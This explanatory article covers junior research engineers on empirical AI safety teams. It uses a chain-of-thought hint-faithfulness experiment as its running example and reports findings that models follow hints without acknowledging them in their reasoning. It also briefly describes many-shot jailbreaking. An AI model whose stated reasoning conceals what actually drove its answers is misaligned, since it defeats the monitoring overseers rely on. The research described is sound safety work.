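# Junior research engineers on senior-directed empirical AI safety projects

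## Who does what on an empirical safety team

Empirical alignment researchers run experiments on existing AI models to learn how models come to act against their developers' intentions and how to prevent it. The work takes ideas and a lot of software, because someone has to write the code that sends thousands of questions to a model, stores and scores the answers, and plots the results. Often an experienced researcher chooses the research question, and a colleague who is new to research turns it into an experiment. Since at least 2021, when Andy Jones made the case for engineers in a post, people in the field have argued about whether such colleagues or good ideas are in shorter supply.

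### The hint experiment

A simple experiment shows what the work looks like. Large language models, the systems behind chatbots such as Claude and ChatGPT, often write out their reasoning, called the chain of thought (CoT), before they answer. Safety teams would like to monitor models by reading this text, which works only if it accurately reflects what influenced the answer.

A team asks a model the same multiple-choice question twice. The first prompt (the text that the model receives) contains only the question. The second adds a hint, such as a remark that a Stanford professor favours answer A. If the model's answer switches to A, the hint probably caused the switch, and the team checks whether the chain of thought mentions it. Researchers use "faithfulness" to mean roughly the share of switches in which the chain of thought mentions the hint, corrected for answers that change by chance.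 *Unspoken Hints* (2025) describes the design as three conditions: no hint, a correct hint and an incorrect hint.

Turpin and colleagues (2023) and Chen and colleagues (2025) found that a hint shifts a model's answers even when the chain of thought never refers to the hint, as *Thought Branches* (2025) recounts. In 2026 Redwood Research, a safety nonprofit, repeated Chen and colleagues' version on thirty models in *Hint-based CoT faithfulness evals still mostly work*. The questions came from MMLU, a broad test of academic and professional knowledge, and GPQA, a harder set of graduate-level science questions. Redwood asked each question with six kinds of hint in turn. Some were mild, such as a user who thinks the answer is X. Others looked like an invitation to cheat, such as leaked grading code containing the answer. Claude Sonnet 4.5 alone produced some 19,000 hinted answers, far too many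 to read, so a second language model, the judge, checked whether each chain of thought both mentioned the hint and relied on it.

All thirty models sometimes followed incorrect hints, and all were more faithful when the hint was wrong than when it was right, by a median of 34 percentage points. Which text a team reads also matters. *Why Models Know But Don't Say* (Young, 2026) gave misleading hints to 12 open-weight models (models whose parameters anyone can download) and collected 10,506 cases in which a model followed one. In 55.4% of these cases, the reasoning contained words about the hint but the answer that a user would see did not. In another 11.8%, neither contained them.

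### From question to paper

An empirical safety project has seven steps: choose a question, scope it, build, run, check, interpret and write. On a senior-directed project, an experienced researcher, called the supervisor (or "mentor" in fellowship programmes), sets the question and the criteria for success, and meets regularly with the people doing the work.

The supervisor chooses the research question. Ethan Perez, who leads alignment projects at Anthropic, explains in *Tips for Empirical Alignment Research* (2024) that he is "often the person doing the direction setting" when a collaborator is on a first research project, so he gives more weight to the collaborator's execution. Redwood's replication started similarly, when Fabien Roger, a researcher at Anthropic, pointed out a mistake in the system cards that Anthropic publishes with its new models. Anthropic had written there that recent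 Claude models hardly used hints any more, and the experiment would have been useless if that were true.

Scoping means narrowing the question to one that a few people can finish, by choosing the models, the test questions, the hints, and what result would count as an answer. The supervisor and junior share this step. Perez advises juniors to take the general direction from the senior person and explore more specific questions within it, such as which methods seem most likely to work. Scoping includes de-risking, which means using the simplest possible test to find out whether an idea deserves a full experiment. Here, typing a few questions with hints into a chat window would be enough.

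The junior engineer builds and runs the experiments. The code has to insert the hints, query thirty models, extract the chosen letter from each reply and pass the transcripts to the judge, and the junior has to notice when any of this breaks. Perez divides projects into exploratory, execution and writing phases, and the execution phase takes the "vast majority of the time". MAIA, an AI safety group at MIT, teaches a slightly different division into exploration, hypothesis-testing and distillation. Under either scheme, an idea that passes its early tests becomes an extended project, with shared and reviewed code and larger experiments.

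Checking also starts with the junior, who has seen the most raw results. One error in the hint experiment is easy to miss. A correct hint counts only on questions that the model got wrong without help, but models sometimes get such a question right on a second attempt even without the hint. The score then records an unfaithful switch when the model simply solved the problem. Redwood asked the model each of these questions five times without the hint and dropped every one it answered correctly at least once, about 41% of them. The median gap fell from 34 points to 19, though it persisted in all thirty models. The choice of judge also mattered. Claude 3 Opus found much less faithfulness than Claude Opus 4.8 did in the same transcripts, and without trusted labels nobody can tell which is right.

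Supervisor and junior interpret the results together, usually in a weekly meeting, and this is probably where experience matters most. Suppose a model is given a hint and its chain of thought never mentions it. *Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?* (2025) argues that the reasoning can still be faithful, so the omission alone doesn't show that the text hides the real reason for the answer. Sometimes the hint's influence is visible in the reasoning, as when one model stretched the phrase "electrical path" to mean a physical path that must stay clear. A hint might also cause one glaring error, or a slight bias that builds up over many sentences. *Thought Branches* separates these possibilities by restarting the model's reasoning from different points and comparing the final answers. Coding that test is engineering work, but someone first has to see the need for it, which takes research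 taste, the ability to pick questions and experiments that turn out to be worth doing.

The junior usually drafts the paper and the supervisor comments. Perez allows two to four weeks or more for this, partly because a draft shows which experiments are still missing. In Redwood's project, the write-up took perhaps 22 to 24 of about 28 working hours, because an automated scaffold (software that lets a language model write and run code on its own) did most of the junior's work. It carried out the experiments, nearly all of which a person had thought of.

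### Three ways to be junior

A research engineer on a research team mainly builds and runs the software that its experiments need. A "junior" research engineer may be new to software, new to machine learning (ML) or new to research, and each gap causes different problems. Someone new to software would struggle to get the hint experiment running. Someone new to ML could write the code, but might not know how to fine-tune a model (train it further on fresh examples) or why the same prompt yields different answers on different tries. Someone new to research might build everything correctly but not think to re-ask the questions without the hint.

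On senior-directed projects, a junior is a person new to research who works on questions that someone else has scoped, whatever their age or software experience.

Many juniors in this sense are experienced programmers. FAR.AI, a research nonprofit in Berkeley, aims its *Research Engineer (Expression of Interest)* partly at people who want to move from software engineering, and treats significant experience in software or applied ML as essential. Shah (2025), in *AGI Safety and Alignment Google DeepMind is hiring*, invited applications from strong software engineers with only "some ML background", and mentioned a colleague who had joined after more than ten years in industry. For its *Research Engineer / Scientist, Alignment Science* post, which had a base salary of $315,000 to $340,000 in early 2026, Anthropic looks for significant software, ML or research engineering experience. It also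 looks for some experience of empirical AI research, so a complete newcomer to research would be at a disadvantage.

Newcomers have a better chance with a fellowship, a paid placement of several months in which a junior does a research project under a supervisor. Anthropic does not require its fellows to have a PhD, prior ML experience or published papers. MATS, a nonprofit that runs fellowships in Berkeley and London, also welcomes technical applicants without ML experience, according to *MATS Winter 2027 applications are now open*. USC Viterbi's *Apply Today Anthropic Fellows Program* recommends the January 2027 cohort to recent and soon-to-be graduates, though the program's main technical requirement is strong Python programming. All of this describes the people employers hope to attract, and those they hire may have more experience than the minimum.

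### What each kind of employer provides

Safety teams at AI companies can offer resources that outsiders rarely get. *The AGI Safety and Alignment Team at Google DeepMind* (2026) lists access to frontier (most capable) models, information about how the company produced them, and substantial compute (processor time for experiments). Shah says that Google's infrastructure makes everything "medium hard", including small experiments that would be easy elsewhere, so his team tries to use outside tools to validate such work early on. A small engineering group supports the researchers' infrastructure.

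In 2025 most members of Shah's team chose their own projects, provided they could persuade him of the project's value and find enough collaborators. A new hire there might therefore not work on a senior-directed project. Anthropic describes its research as a few large-scale efforts by a single team, and counts experience with complex shared codebases in an applicant's favour. Neither company mentions an end date for these staff jobs.

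Shah also estimated that, for increases of up to 25%, adding a given percentage of people to his team would have about ten times the impact of adding the same percentage of compute. By that estimate, people were close to being the team's limiting factor, meaning the only input that would raise its output if increased. However, "people" includes scientists as well as engineers.

Nonprofits have less compute to advertise and say more about how they train engineers. FAR.AI holds regular project meetings intended to develop engineers' research taste and code reviews intended to develop their programming style. It also expects engineers to help shape the research direction and credits them as authors. Before hiring, it runs a paid work trial, one to two weeks of real or realistic work on which it bases its decision. FAR.AI's job posting is undated and describes a staff of only twelve, so the terms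 may well have changed.

The UK's AI Security Institute is a good example of a government institute. In *Research Engineer/Research Scientist*, an advert with a June 2026 deadline, it offers pre-release access to several frontier models and "ample compute". Its Model Transparency team, led by Joseph Bloom and advised by Geoffrey Irving, can also read reasoning traces from several AI companies. This is a real advantage for the hint experiment, because Redwood could see only summaries of the newest closed models' reasoning. Building the tools is a large part of the job, so a new engineer should not expect a finished codebase.

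Fellowships publish the most exact terms. MATS's *Autumn 2026* programme lasts ten weeks. Fellows meet a mentor for at least an hour a week, and most also have a weekly meeting with a research manager, who helps when a project is stuck. The winter programme lasts twelve weeks and provides a stipend of $6,400 a month, plus up to $16,000 a month for compute on technical tracks. According to *Applying to MATS*, fellows have typically submitted a research plan during the programme and presented a poster at the end. Those who do well can apply for a further six to twelve months.

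How much a MATS fellow decides depends on the mentor. The Anthropic mentors pitch projects in the first week, and fellows get about a week to try and de-risk them before submitting their preferences. Whoever pitched a project then becomes its primary mentor and the main decision-maker on its milestones. The mentors for cybersecurity benchmarks assign the direction and leave fellows "significant tactical freedom". One biosecurity mentor gives fellows wide latitude over the topic but won't debug code. Juniors on senior-directed projects do the work of what MATS calls Iterators, who run experiments fast. MATS also trains Connectors, who originate research agendas, and Amplifiers, who manage and support research.

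Anthropic's fellowship runs for four months, down from the six announced for the first cohort. Fellows are not employees. They receive about $15,000 a month for compute and mostly work outside the company's systems. Anthropic expects them to use open models and public APIs, which let anyone's program send requests to a model. A fellow could run the whole hint experiment with these tools.

### Engineer, scientist or both

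Employers disagree about whether building experiments and designing them are the same job. The AI Security Institute separates the two most clearly. Its research scientists propose and design experiments, analyse the results and write them up, while its research engineers build the systems that make the research possible and fast. It asks scientists for research taste and engineers for production-quality code, but it invites candidates anywhere "along the spectrum" and asks which way they lean. Both must be able to supervise AI agents, programs that carry out tasks with little human help. Under this division, a scientist might well write and run the hint experiment on a platform built by an engineer.

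Google DeepMind kept separate adverts for engineers and scientists in 2025. Shah did not expect engineers to have a PhD, and he would accept scientists without one if they had comparable research skill. By 2026 his team thought of the role as "member of technical staff", with some people leaning towards engineering and others towards science, but the company still recruits under the older title. Google DeepMind's *Research Engineer, AGI Safety and Alignment, DeepMind* (2026) requires a bachelor's degree or equivalent experience and three years in software development, ML engineering or ML research. For a neighbouring team, *Research Scientist Gemini Safety* requires a PhD or equivalent experience.

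Anthropic has merged its engineer and scientist titles. In 2024 it advertised for a *Research Engineer, Alignment Science*. By early 2026 the title was "Research Engineer / Scientist", and it was still in use at the end of June (*Research Engineer / Scientist, Alignment*, 2026). The job itself seems to have changed less than its title. Anthropic already wanted people in 2024 who could describe themselves as both scientist and engineer, and under the joint title it still told applicants what they would do "as a Research Engineer".

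## The claim that engineers, not ideas, are in short supply

In *AI Safety Needs Great Engineers*, Andy Jones (2021), an engineer at Anthropic, argued that the field was short of engineers. He wrote that Anthropic would welcome more researchers and operations staff, but that a shortage of great engineers was what limited its safety work. He added that several other AI safety organisations felt the same, but did not name them. Even then, Anthropic drew no hard line between researchers and engineers. The post was a recruiting pitch, but readers can check each step of its argument.

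### Jones's argument

Jones's argument starts with GPT-3, the language model that OpenAI released in May 2020. GPT-3 did surprisingly well at a wide range of tasks, and Jones thought it plausible that it already had some of the problems of later, more dangerous systems. People in AI safety, who until then could only predict what might go wrong, could now run experiments on a real model and try out fixes. Jones estimated that each project needed hundreds of thousands to millions of lines of custom code. Few people in the field had learned to manage codebases that large, so a lack of engineering skill held the work back.

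How well this claim applies to a project depends mostly on how much software the project needs. A team that trains its own large models has to split the work across many machines and keep them all running. The hint experiment needs much less software, because the companies that built the models also run them. Jones wrote while working at a company that trains models, so his estimate probably doesn't apply to a small nonprofit or to a fellow with a ten-week project.

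Jones also argued that engineers do more than tidy up after researchers. In the older arrangement, a researcher writes a rough prototype and hands it to an engineer to rebuild properly. With large models, the prototype takes serious engineering, so whoever has the idea needs to be an engineer or work with one from the start. One of Anthropic's purest researchers had spent a week rewriting a protocol that lets programs on different machines call one another, and some of its purest engineers had spent weeks studying learning curves, which show how a model improves during training. Jones thought the older view did harm because engineers who believed it applied for research posts instead and did badly against criteria that didn't suit them.

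His best-known evidence is that the GPT-3 paper's first two authors, Tom Brown and Ben Mann, were both engineers. The paper's contribution statement partly supports him. *Language Models are Few-Shot Learners* (Brown, Mann et al., 2020) lists both among seven people who built the large models and the training infrastructure, four of whom also ran the pre-training experiments. But it also credits Jared Kaplan and Sam McCandlish with first predicting that a giant language model would keep improving, and Alec Radford with first showing that language models can pick up a task from a few examples. OpenAI plainly needed excellent engineers and gave them credit. However, a project can need more engineers than people with ideas and still find engineers more easily, so the statement doesn't show which were in shorter supply, and GPT-3 wasn't a safety project.

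Jones offered readers a test for deciding whether to apply. He said they should apply if they could, with a few weeks' work, write a new feature or fix a serious bug in a major machine learning library such as PyTorch, or if they could reach that level with a month or two of effort. Programmers submit such a change as a "pull request", which the library's maintainers review before they accept it. Jones liked the test because it resembled what he and his colleagues did all day. A few days later, in a message to a mailing list for women in machine learning, Jones (2021), in *[Job] AI Safety Needs Great Engineers / Engineering at Anthropic*, wrote that writing pull requests was what "all our research reduces to". For the second half of the test, he asked engineers he met in person for their thoughts on AI and the future, and wanted a nuanced answer.

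One reader pointed out that a candidate has to find something worth changing before writing the change, which takes long experience with the library. Another complained that "great" was too vague. Jones replied that he had kept it broad on purpose, because he and several other engineers had tried to define great software engineering and kept missing the point. They wanted tacit skill, and the pull request was the best description they had. That is a fair reply to a job applicant, but it makes the shortage hard for an outsider to verify, because nobody can count the people with a skill that employers recognise only when they see it.

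### From great engineers to juniors

Jones wrote that every engineer then at Anthropic had been a great software engineer before joining. He treated that and being easy to get on with as hard requirements, and everything else as a bonus, including experience with distributed systems (programs spread over many machines) and the ability to read machine learning papers. He had meant to publish a companion post on how to reach the required level, but found the subject much harder than he expected and referred readers to a career guide instead.

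The claimed shortage puzzled one reader, because most people at meetups of effective altruists, who often worry about AI, seemed to be software engineers in Boston and the San Francisco Bay Area. Jones replied that some engineers hadn't heard that safety teams wanted them, and that many lacked the right experience, more often in numerical and distributed systems than in machine learning. Anthropic was also looking for "very, very good software engineers" and wanted staff to spend at least a quarter of each month in San Francisco. Jones admitted that the company lost some talent because of the location rule. Part of the shortage therefore came from Anthropic's own choices about whom to hire and where.

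Jones specifically wanted experienced programmers who were new to research. He told one such reader that someone with the right mathematics could learn enough machine learning in a few months of full-time study that it would no longer be the obstacle. He did not mean people still learning to write software, some of whom were also new to research. The claim began to be applied to them too, because "the field needs engineers" sounds like an invitation to anyone who can code.

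Programmes for less experienced people predate Jones's post, however. Redwood Research and Lightcone Infrastructure's *Apply to the ML for Alignment Bootcamp* offered about 20 people three weeks of training in machine learning engineering, and applications closed eight days before his post appeared. The organisers wanted a mixture of students, young professionals and people already working on alignment. Redwood Research's *Apply to the second iteration of the ML for Alignment Bootcamp*, which advertised about 40 places, reports that 28 people took part in the first round and that several were by then working full-time on alignment. That is encouraging, but some participants had already worked in the field professionally, and Redwood did not say which participants got the jobs.

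Redwood Research had also been a little less strict than Anthropic about experience. In a public Q&A in October 2021, it said that some people without much professional experience were qualified for its infrastructure engineering role because they had written a lot of Python and web software as a hobby. It still wanted people who could build web systems quickly, and it advised most others to get a demanding engineering job first, for example at a start-up.

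Over the next year, writers of career guides, starter packs and a plan for a Stanford student group linked to Jones's post. The boldest piece, *Even More Early-Career EAs Should Try AI Safety Technical Research* (2022), argued that a plurality of early-career effective altruists should try technical safety research for a few months, mainly because the problem was important and few people, perhaps 100 to 200, were working on it full-time. It contrasted researchers who thought only a handful of extraordinary minds could help with others, for example at Redwood and Anthropic, who seemed to value very able people doing machine learning engineering or even data labelling, a very different standard from a test based on PyTorch. The author withdrew the conclusion in May 2023, after coming to see governance work as more tractable and alignment research as less so.

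Others extended the claim to different jobs. Ought, a research organisation building an AI research assistant, argued in November 2022 that safety also needed "great product builders". It said that ideas about what to build were not enough without teams to build it, and called for web developers, designers and product managers, roles it was hiring for at the time.

The Fund for Alignment Research, now called FAR.AI, came closest to offering senior-directed projects. Its founders had noticed that many academic and independent researchers wanted more collaborators, and that many talented people wanted to help but had no way to get involved. In July 2022 it advertised for research engineers on contracts of six to twelve months, at $50 to $100 an hour, to form "a technical team as a service" for researchers with their own agendas. On this account, there were engineers and work for them, but the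 researchers lacked an organisation to recruit, train and manage the engineers.

One of those researchers was Ethan Perez. Open Philanthropy, a large funder of AI safety work, recommended $425,800 for salaries and equipment so that he could hire and supervise four engineers on projects about misalignment in language models. It later recommended another $463,693 for research he led over 18 months. A funder that pays for four engineers under one researcher must believe that the researcher has enough questions to keep them busy and enough time to supervise them. Jones's argument leaves out the need for supervision time.

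### What other employers said they lacked

Jones singled out engineers. Most employers who described their needs around then asked for something broader.

Paul Christiano's alignment team at OpenAI had made a similar appeal in 2020. *Hiring engineers and researchers to help align GPT-3* said that the team had real problems to work on, money and "a research vision to execute on", and that its bottleneck was excellent researchers and engineers. About 60% of the team's effort went into training models to summarise texts too long for human trainers to read, which it considered conceptually straightforward but with significant engineering and machine learning challenges. That fits Jones's argument well, since the team already had the idea and the difficulty lay in building it. But a fifth of its effort went into problems that nobody yet knew how to approach. The team also wanted to add only one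 or two people to its existing seven, which suggests that the shortage was small, even if suitable people were hard to find.

Redwood Research's answers from October 2021 are more useful, because somebody asked directly what would hold it back over the next five years. Redwood then had ten staff and was trying to stop a story-writing model from describing injuries. It expected to struggle to hire people who were good at some combination of leading machine learning projects, executing them, and reasoning about how to attack alignment problems. It also thought it might run out of sufficiently compelling applied research, because the underlying theory was underdeveloped, and might have difficulty staying functional and coordinated as it grew.

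Engineers appear in this list only in the first item, under "executing", alongside people who can lead. The second item is a shortage of ideas, or at least of good ones. Yet in the same session Redwood guessed that researchers had done less than half of the alignment work possible with the models of the day, and that there might be ten or more projects left as helpful as OpenAI's work on learning to summarise from human feedback. The two statements can both be true, because ten such projects could occupy ten people for years, while an organisation that planned to grow a lot might finish them and need theorists to supply more. Redwood was guessing in both cases and did not claim much confidence.

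Redwood again named projects, institutions and people when asked what the field would need to employ a thousand people. It estimated that the field had very roughly 100 researchers, and guessed that another 30 to 100 would start working on alignment if the right institutions existed. This agrees with what the Fund for Alignment Research noticed the following year.

Jones's post named Redwood among the groups that engineers should apply to. Six days later, Redwood published its own list of vacancies. In *Redwood Research is hiring for several roles*, Jack R and billzito (2021) ranked the roles by how much Redwood wanted more applications for each at the time. An operations generalist came first, and research and engineering staff, as a single category, came second. They said the ranking was good for about a month, and it may only mean that plenty of technical people had already applied. Still,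 it fits poorly with the idea that every safety group needed engineers most urgently.

Later statements follow the same pattern. In July 2023, on the AXRP podcast episode *Superalignment with Jan Leike*, Jan Leike described OpenAI's new team for aligning superhuman AI. OpenAI had promised the team 20% of the compute it had secured so far, and Leike said they were hiring a lot of people, in particular machine learning researchers and engineers, without ranking one above the other. *AI safety technical research*, a guide from the careers charity 80,000 Hours, said that promising new research directions were appearing all the time, which suggests that questions were plentiful. But the guide also judged research lead roles, which involve proposing projects and managing a team, "probably higher-impact" than the contributor roles that most engineers fill.

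If *AI safety technical research career review*, the forum version of that guide, is right about lead roles, the scarcest people may have been those who could turn a promising direction into a project for others to work on. Redwood's first item describes much the same kind of person.

### The claim as a formula

These statements are hard to compare because "bottleneck" can mean almost anything that an employer would like more of. A simple formula makes the claim precise:

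output = min(questions, engineer-weeks / weeks per question, supervision hours / hours per question, compute / compute per question)

Output is the number of questions a team answers in a given period, and "min" means the smallest of the four numbers in the brackets. Economists call this a fixed-proportions or Leontief production function. The smallest number limits output, so increasing only the others has no effect. Jones claims that the second number was the smallest for safety teams in 2021.

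A hypothetical team of six engineers has a list of 20 questions and a 13-week quarter to work on them. Each question takes six engineer-weeks and nine hours of supervision, and the supervisor can spare ten hours a week.

| Input | Available in the quarter | Needed per question | Questions it allows |
|---|---|---|---|
| Questions | 20 | 1 | 20 |
| Engineering | 78 engineer-weeks | 6 engineer-weeks | 13 |
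| Supervision | 130 hours | 9 hours | 14.4 |
| Compute | ample | any amount | no limit |

The team answers 13 questions and leaves seven on the list, so Jones is right about this team. A seventh engineer like the others would have time for 2.2 more questions, raising the engineering limit to 15.2, but the supervisor has time for only 14.4. The seventh engineer would therefore add only 1.4 questions, and an eighth would add none. (Fractions stand for work that is partly done when the quarter ends.)

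Now suppose the seventh engineer is a junior who builds as fast as the others but needs 18 hours of supervision per question, twice as much as they do. The other six use 117 of the supervisor's hours on their 13 questions, which leaves 13 hours, enough for about 0.7 of a question from the junior.

Even this small gain depends on the supervisor protecting time for the other six. If the junior gets enough help to stay busy all quarter, they finish 2.2 questions but use 39 hours of the supervisor's time. The remaining 91 hours cover only 10.1 questions from everyone else, so the team's total falls to 12.3, lower than before it hired anybody. An employer in this position could truthfully report a shortage of engineers and still turn juniors away. Hiring a junior looks better over a year, since one who needs only the usual nine hours per question by the second quarter adds 1.4 questions a quarter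 from then on.

Supervision also limits the gain from faster engineering. If the original six engineers halve the time they spend on each question, perhaps with AI coding agents, they have time for 26 questions, but supervision still limits the team to 14.4, an increase in output of 11%. The team runs out of questions only if the supervisor also needs just six hours per question, which raises the supervision limit above 20.

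### Where the formula is too simple

Inputs can partly replace one another. Suppose that the seven experienced engineers relieve the supervisor of two hours of work a week by reviewing one another's experiments. This takes about two-thirds of an engineer-week of their time over the quarter and raises output from 14.4 to 15.1. A seventh engineer who makes this possible adds about 2.1 questions, nearly three times as many as the junior does. Perhaps this is part of what Jones meant by "great". Compute can also save engineering time when a team runs slow code on more machines instead of improving it. With enough substitution, no single input limits output, and a little more of any input raises it slightly.

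The formula also gives every question equal value, which matters much more for the argument about ideas. Suppose five of the team's 20 questions are worth ten points each and the other fifteen one point each. The team does the best ones first, so its 13 answers are worth 58 points. A seventh experienced engineer adds 1.4 points, because only minor questions are left. Replacing a minor question with a new ten-point one adds nine. Even with seven unanswered questions and too few engineers to reach them, the team would gain about six times as much from a good idea as from another engineer. Redwood's worry about "sufficiently compelling" research was of this kind, and a long list of possible projects does not resolve it.

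Experiments suggest further experiments, so engineers' work also produces new questions. If each answer suggests one new question on average, the original team's list stays at 20. If only every second answer does, and nobody adds questions from elsewhere, the list shrinks to 13.5 after one quarter and to seven after two. The team then runs out of questions before the end of the third quarter, although it began the year short of engineers. Whether engineers or ideas are in short supply can therefore change over time. Hiring engineers may also help a team find better questions by letting it learn faster, a benefit not included in the one-quarter calculation.

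The formula lists questions and supervision separately, but choosing questions also takes time, usually the supervisor's. A senior researcher who spends the week debugging with a junior has less time to think about what to study next, so an apparent shortage of ideas may be a shortage of senior researchers' time. The formula also omits institutions, though Redwood and the Fund for Alignment Research both thought that willing people were idle because they had nowhere to work.

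### What would show that ideas are the limit

Job adverts are poor evidence of whether engineers or ideas are scarcer, because a team that lacks good questions can't advertise for them as easily as for an engineer, and may just hire more cautiously. Salaries would normally help, because employers pay more for scarce skills, but Anthropic now offers one salary range for a joint engineer and scientist role, which hides any difference between the two.

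Better evidence would come from inside teams. If ideas are in shorter supply than engineers, we would expect capable engineers to be waiting for projects or working on ones their own supervisors rate as minor. We would also expect employers with money for hiring to turn down engineers they consider good enough, because they have no worthwhile work to give them. A team that grew from six engineers to nine, with supervisors who had time for all of them, would produce more papers but hardly any more results that other researchers use. Separate teams might also keep choosing the same few questions.

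If Jones is right, supervisors should have well-scoped questions that they rated highly a year ago and that nobody has had time to build. Asking them to write and rank such a list in advance would take little effort, and it would make it harder to dismiss a question later just because nobody had answered it. A funder could also run a trial in which some teams get an extra experienced engineer and others get a set of good, already scoped questions from outside. Researchers who didn't know which team got what would judge the results a year later. The closest thing to such a list from 2021 is Redwood's guess that ten or more strong projects remained, which Redwood gave without naming or ranking the projects.

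## Turning a senior's question into a first cheap test

A question on a supervisor's list is rarely ready to test. "Are reasoning models honest about hints?" could occupy a team for a year, and no single result would settle it. The junior engineer's first task is to narrow the question to a claim that an experiment could disprove by the next evening. In *Tips for Empirical Alignment Research*, Perez recommends early experiments that take a day or less. Ideally, he and a collaborator agree on an idea one day, and the collaborator tells him the next day whether it worked.

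### What goes into a brief

A brief is a short note that states the question, what the team will measure, what it will compare the measurement with, and what result would end the project. The junior can draft it, and the supervisor can correct it in a few minutes. These are two briefs for the hint experiment:

| | Poor brief | Usable brief |
|---|---|---|
| Question | Are reasoning models honest about hints? | When a remark about a Stanford professor changes this model's answer, does the chain of thought mention the remark? |
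| Measure | Faithfulness | Share of switched answers whose chain of thought mentions the remark and relies on it; the junior reads every case |
| Comparison | None | The same questions without the remark, five times each |
| Result that would end the project | None | No unmentioned remark in 50 switched answers |

The word "faithfulness" leaves most of the measurement decisions open. In *Lie to Me*, Young (2026) reports that three automatic classifiers gave faithfulness rates up to 12.9 percentage points apart on the same 10,276 answers. For one kind of hint, the classifiers agreed barely more often than chance. The choice of model matters even more. Across the twelve models tested, the share of hint-driven answers that acknowledged the hint ranged from 39.7% to 89.9%. A junior given the poor brief could correctly report almost any number in that range.

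The comparison is easy to forget, but without it the junior can't tell how many answers would have switched by luck.

Without the last row, a disappointing result just leads to another experiment. *Tips and Code for Empirical Research Workflows* (Hughes and Perez, January 2025) suggests asking before each experiment what result you expect and whether learning it would be useful. It also suggests asking whether to try one model and one dataset first, and whether the setup changes too many things at once. If every possible result would lead to the same next step, the experiment isn't worth even a day of work.

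### Which doubt to test first

A project with a good brief can still go wrong in several ways. The model may ignore the hint, the provider may hide the reasoning, or the code may take longer than expected. Steinhardt (2018), in *Research as a Stochastic Decision Process*, proposes a rule for choosing which to investigate first: "reduce uncertainty at the fastest possible rate". He used to start with the easy parts of a project, then often found an obstacle in the hard part that made the whole plan unworkable. Starting with the hardest part isn't always right, because a task can be long and tricky but almost certain to succeed.

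For two tasks that must both succeed, the rule comes down to simple arithmetic. Let p be a task's chance of success and T the time it takes. If task A comes first and fails, the team never has to do task B, so the expected saving is (1 − p of A) × (T of B). A should therefore go first if

(1 − p of A) / (T of A) > (1 − p of B) / (T of B).

The team starts with the task that has the higher chance of failure per hour. In Steinhardt's example, an easy task takes 30 minutes and succeeds 90% of the time, and a hard one takes four hours and succeeds 40% of the time. Because the team can skip the second task if the first fails, doing the easy task first saves 24 minutes on average, and doing the hard one first saves 18. If the hard task took only two hours, the team would do it first.

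This assumes that a failure shows up only at the end of a task. If failure could show up at any time, Steinhardt ranks tasks by −ln(p)/T, and the original hard task ranks slightly higher, at 0.0038 per minute against 0.0035. He admits that such numbers are guesses, and sorts his own tasks into rough classes of likelihood.

Rough guesses are enough to decide which step of the hint experiment to do first. Suppose the code for querying thirty models takes three eight-hour days to build and has a 95% chance of working. Typing questions into a chat window takes an hour, and there is a 30% chance of finding that the model ignores hints. Typing first saves more than seven hours on average, compared with three minutes for building first.

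Steinhardt gets a larger gain by running quick, informative checks on each task before finishing any of them, which he calls de-risking. Someone who needs a large dataset can download a few thousand examples and read several before setting up the rest. A team can also replace a difficult component with a "cheating" version to see how well the whole system could work. In the hint experiment, the junior can read the outputs instead of building an automatic judge, and can start with a blatant hint instead of a subtle one. If a model ignores the blatant hint, it will probably ignore the subtle one too.

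MAIA still has Steinhardt's essay on its reading list. Miranda (2026) teaches much the same idea in a Stanford course under the name "vectoring", a term from Michael Bernstein, and warns that working fast won't rescue a project that has chosen the wrong direction. One reader of Perez's post was less convinced, arguing that abstract ideas in deep learning are very hard to falsify and that one failure teaches little of general use, so researchers do better to try many distinct approaches quickly. That seems right for a project that needs to find a working method. It applies less to the hint experiment, where the biggest early doubt is whether the model follows hints at all, and an hour of typing gives a fair idea of that.

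### De-risking as Hughes and Perez practise it

John Hughes, an independent researcher and 2023 MATS fellow who works with Perez, starts most projects with him in what they call "de-risk mode". The junior works in a notebook, a document that runs small blocks of code one at a time and shows the results under each block. Copying and pasting code is fine, and nobody writes much documentation. Collaborators often discuss what the experiment is for and what to run next, and spend little time reviewing each other's code.

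Perez does about 75% of his work in this mode. He tested many-shot jailbreaking in a notebook of about 50 lines. The technique fills the prompt with examples of an assistant breaking its rules, which gets the model to do the same. A junior who stays with one successful idea until the paper is out will probably spend a smaller share of their time this way than Perez, a senior researcher who explores many ideas.

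Notebooks are also known for bugs. If someone runs the blocks out of order, the result may depend on code that has since changed. Hughes and Perez accept this risk while a mistake would waste only an afternoon. They switch to shared, reviewed code once the idea looks sound and a bug could mean repeating days of work.

### Perez's order of attempts

*Tips for Empirical Alignment Research* lists six methods for getting a model to do something, from cheapest to most expensive. Perez advises against skipping any without a very strong reason. Measuring how often a model hides a hint needs little beyond the first method. The others become useful for the obvious follow-up of getting the model to mention hints more often.

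The junior sends 10 to 100 messages by hand to several models in a chat window, rewriting the prompt whenever a model misunderstands it. This takes an hour or two and costs almost nothing. Twenty questions, each with and without the professor's remark, would show whether the model ever follows the hint and what its reasoning looks like when it does, but they are too few to give a reliable rate. The junior can then ask the model to mention anything that influenced its answer. If that works, the follow-up project may need only one extra sentence in the prompt. There is rarely a good reason to skip this step unless the behaviour appears only in long automated runs or is too rare to catch in 100 messages.

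**A few worked examples.** Next, the junior writes one to ten model answers and puts them in the prompt, which might take an afternoon. For the hint project, each would show reasoning with an open acknowledgement that the professor's remark made a difference. If the model now does the task, it had probably misunderstood the instructions. Examples can also introduce bias. Turpin and colleagues planted some of their biases this way, for instance through a pattern in the position of the answers, so the junior should vary which letter is correct. If the question is how a model behaves without help, the junior should skip this step, because the examples change the behaviour under study.

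**Many examples.** Perez then looks for labelled data and puts as many examples into the prompt as will fit. The data may take time to find or label, and long prompts make every request slower and more expensive. If 200 examples help much more than five, training on them is likely to help too. A junior with no labelled data and no quick way to make any can skip this step.

In **best-of-N sampling**, the model answers the same prompt N times, and a second model picks the best answer. Perez considers eight samples all right and 100 great. The method requires N times as many requests, plus the scoring model, but no training and little tuning. Perez says it often scores as well as reinforcement learning or better.

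For the hint project, this step shows whether the model can produce the right kind of reasoning. If it mentions the hint in 5% of attempts, eight samples have a 34% chance of including at least one mention, and 100 samples have a 99% chance. Reading the highest-scoring samples also reveals faults in the scoring. For example, the judge might give high scores to reasoning that lists every possible influence in a stock phrase, which would be useless for monitoring. The step only makes sense if someone can say how to score an answer.

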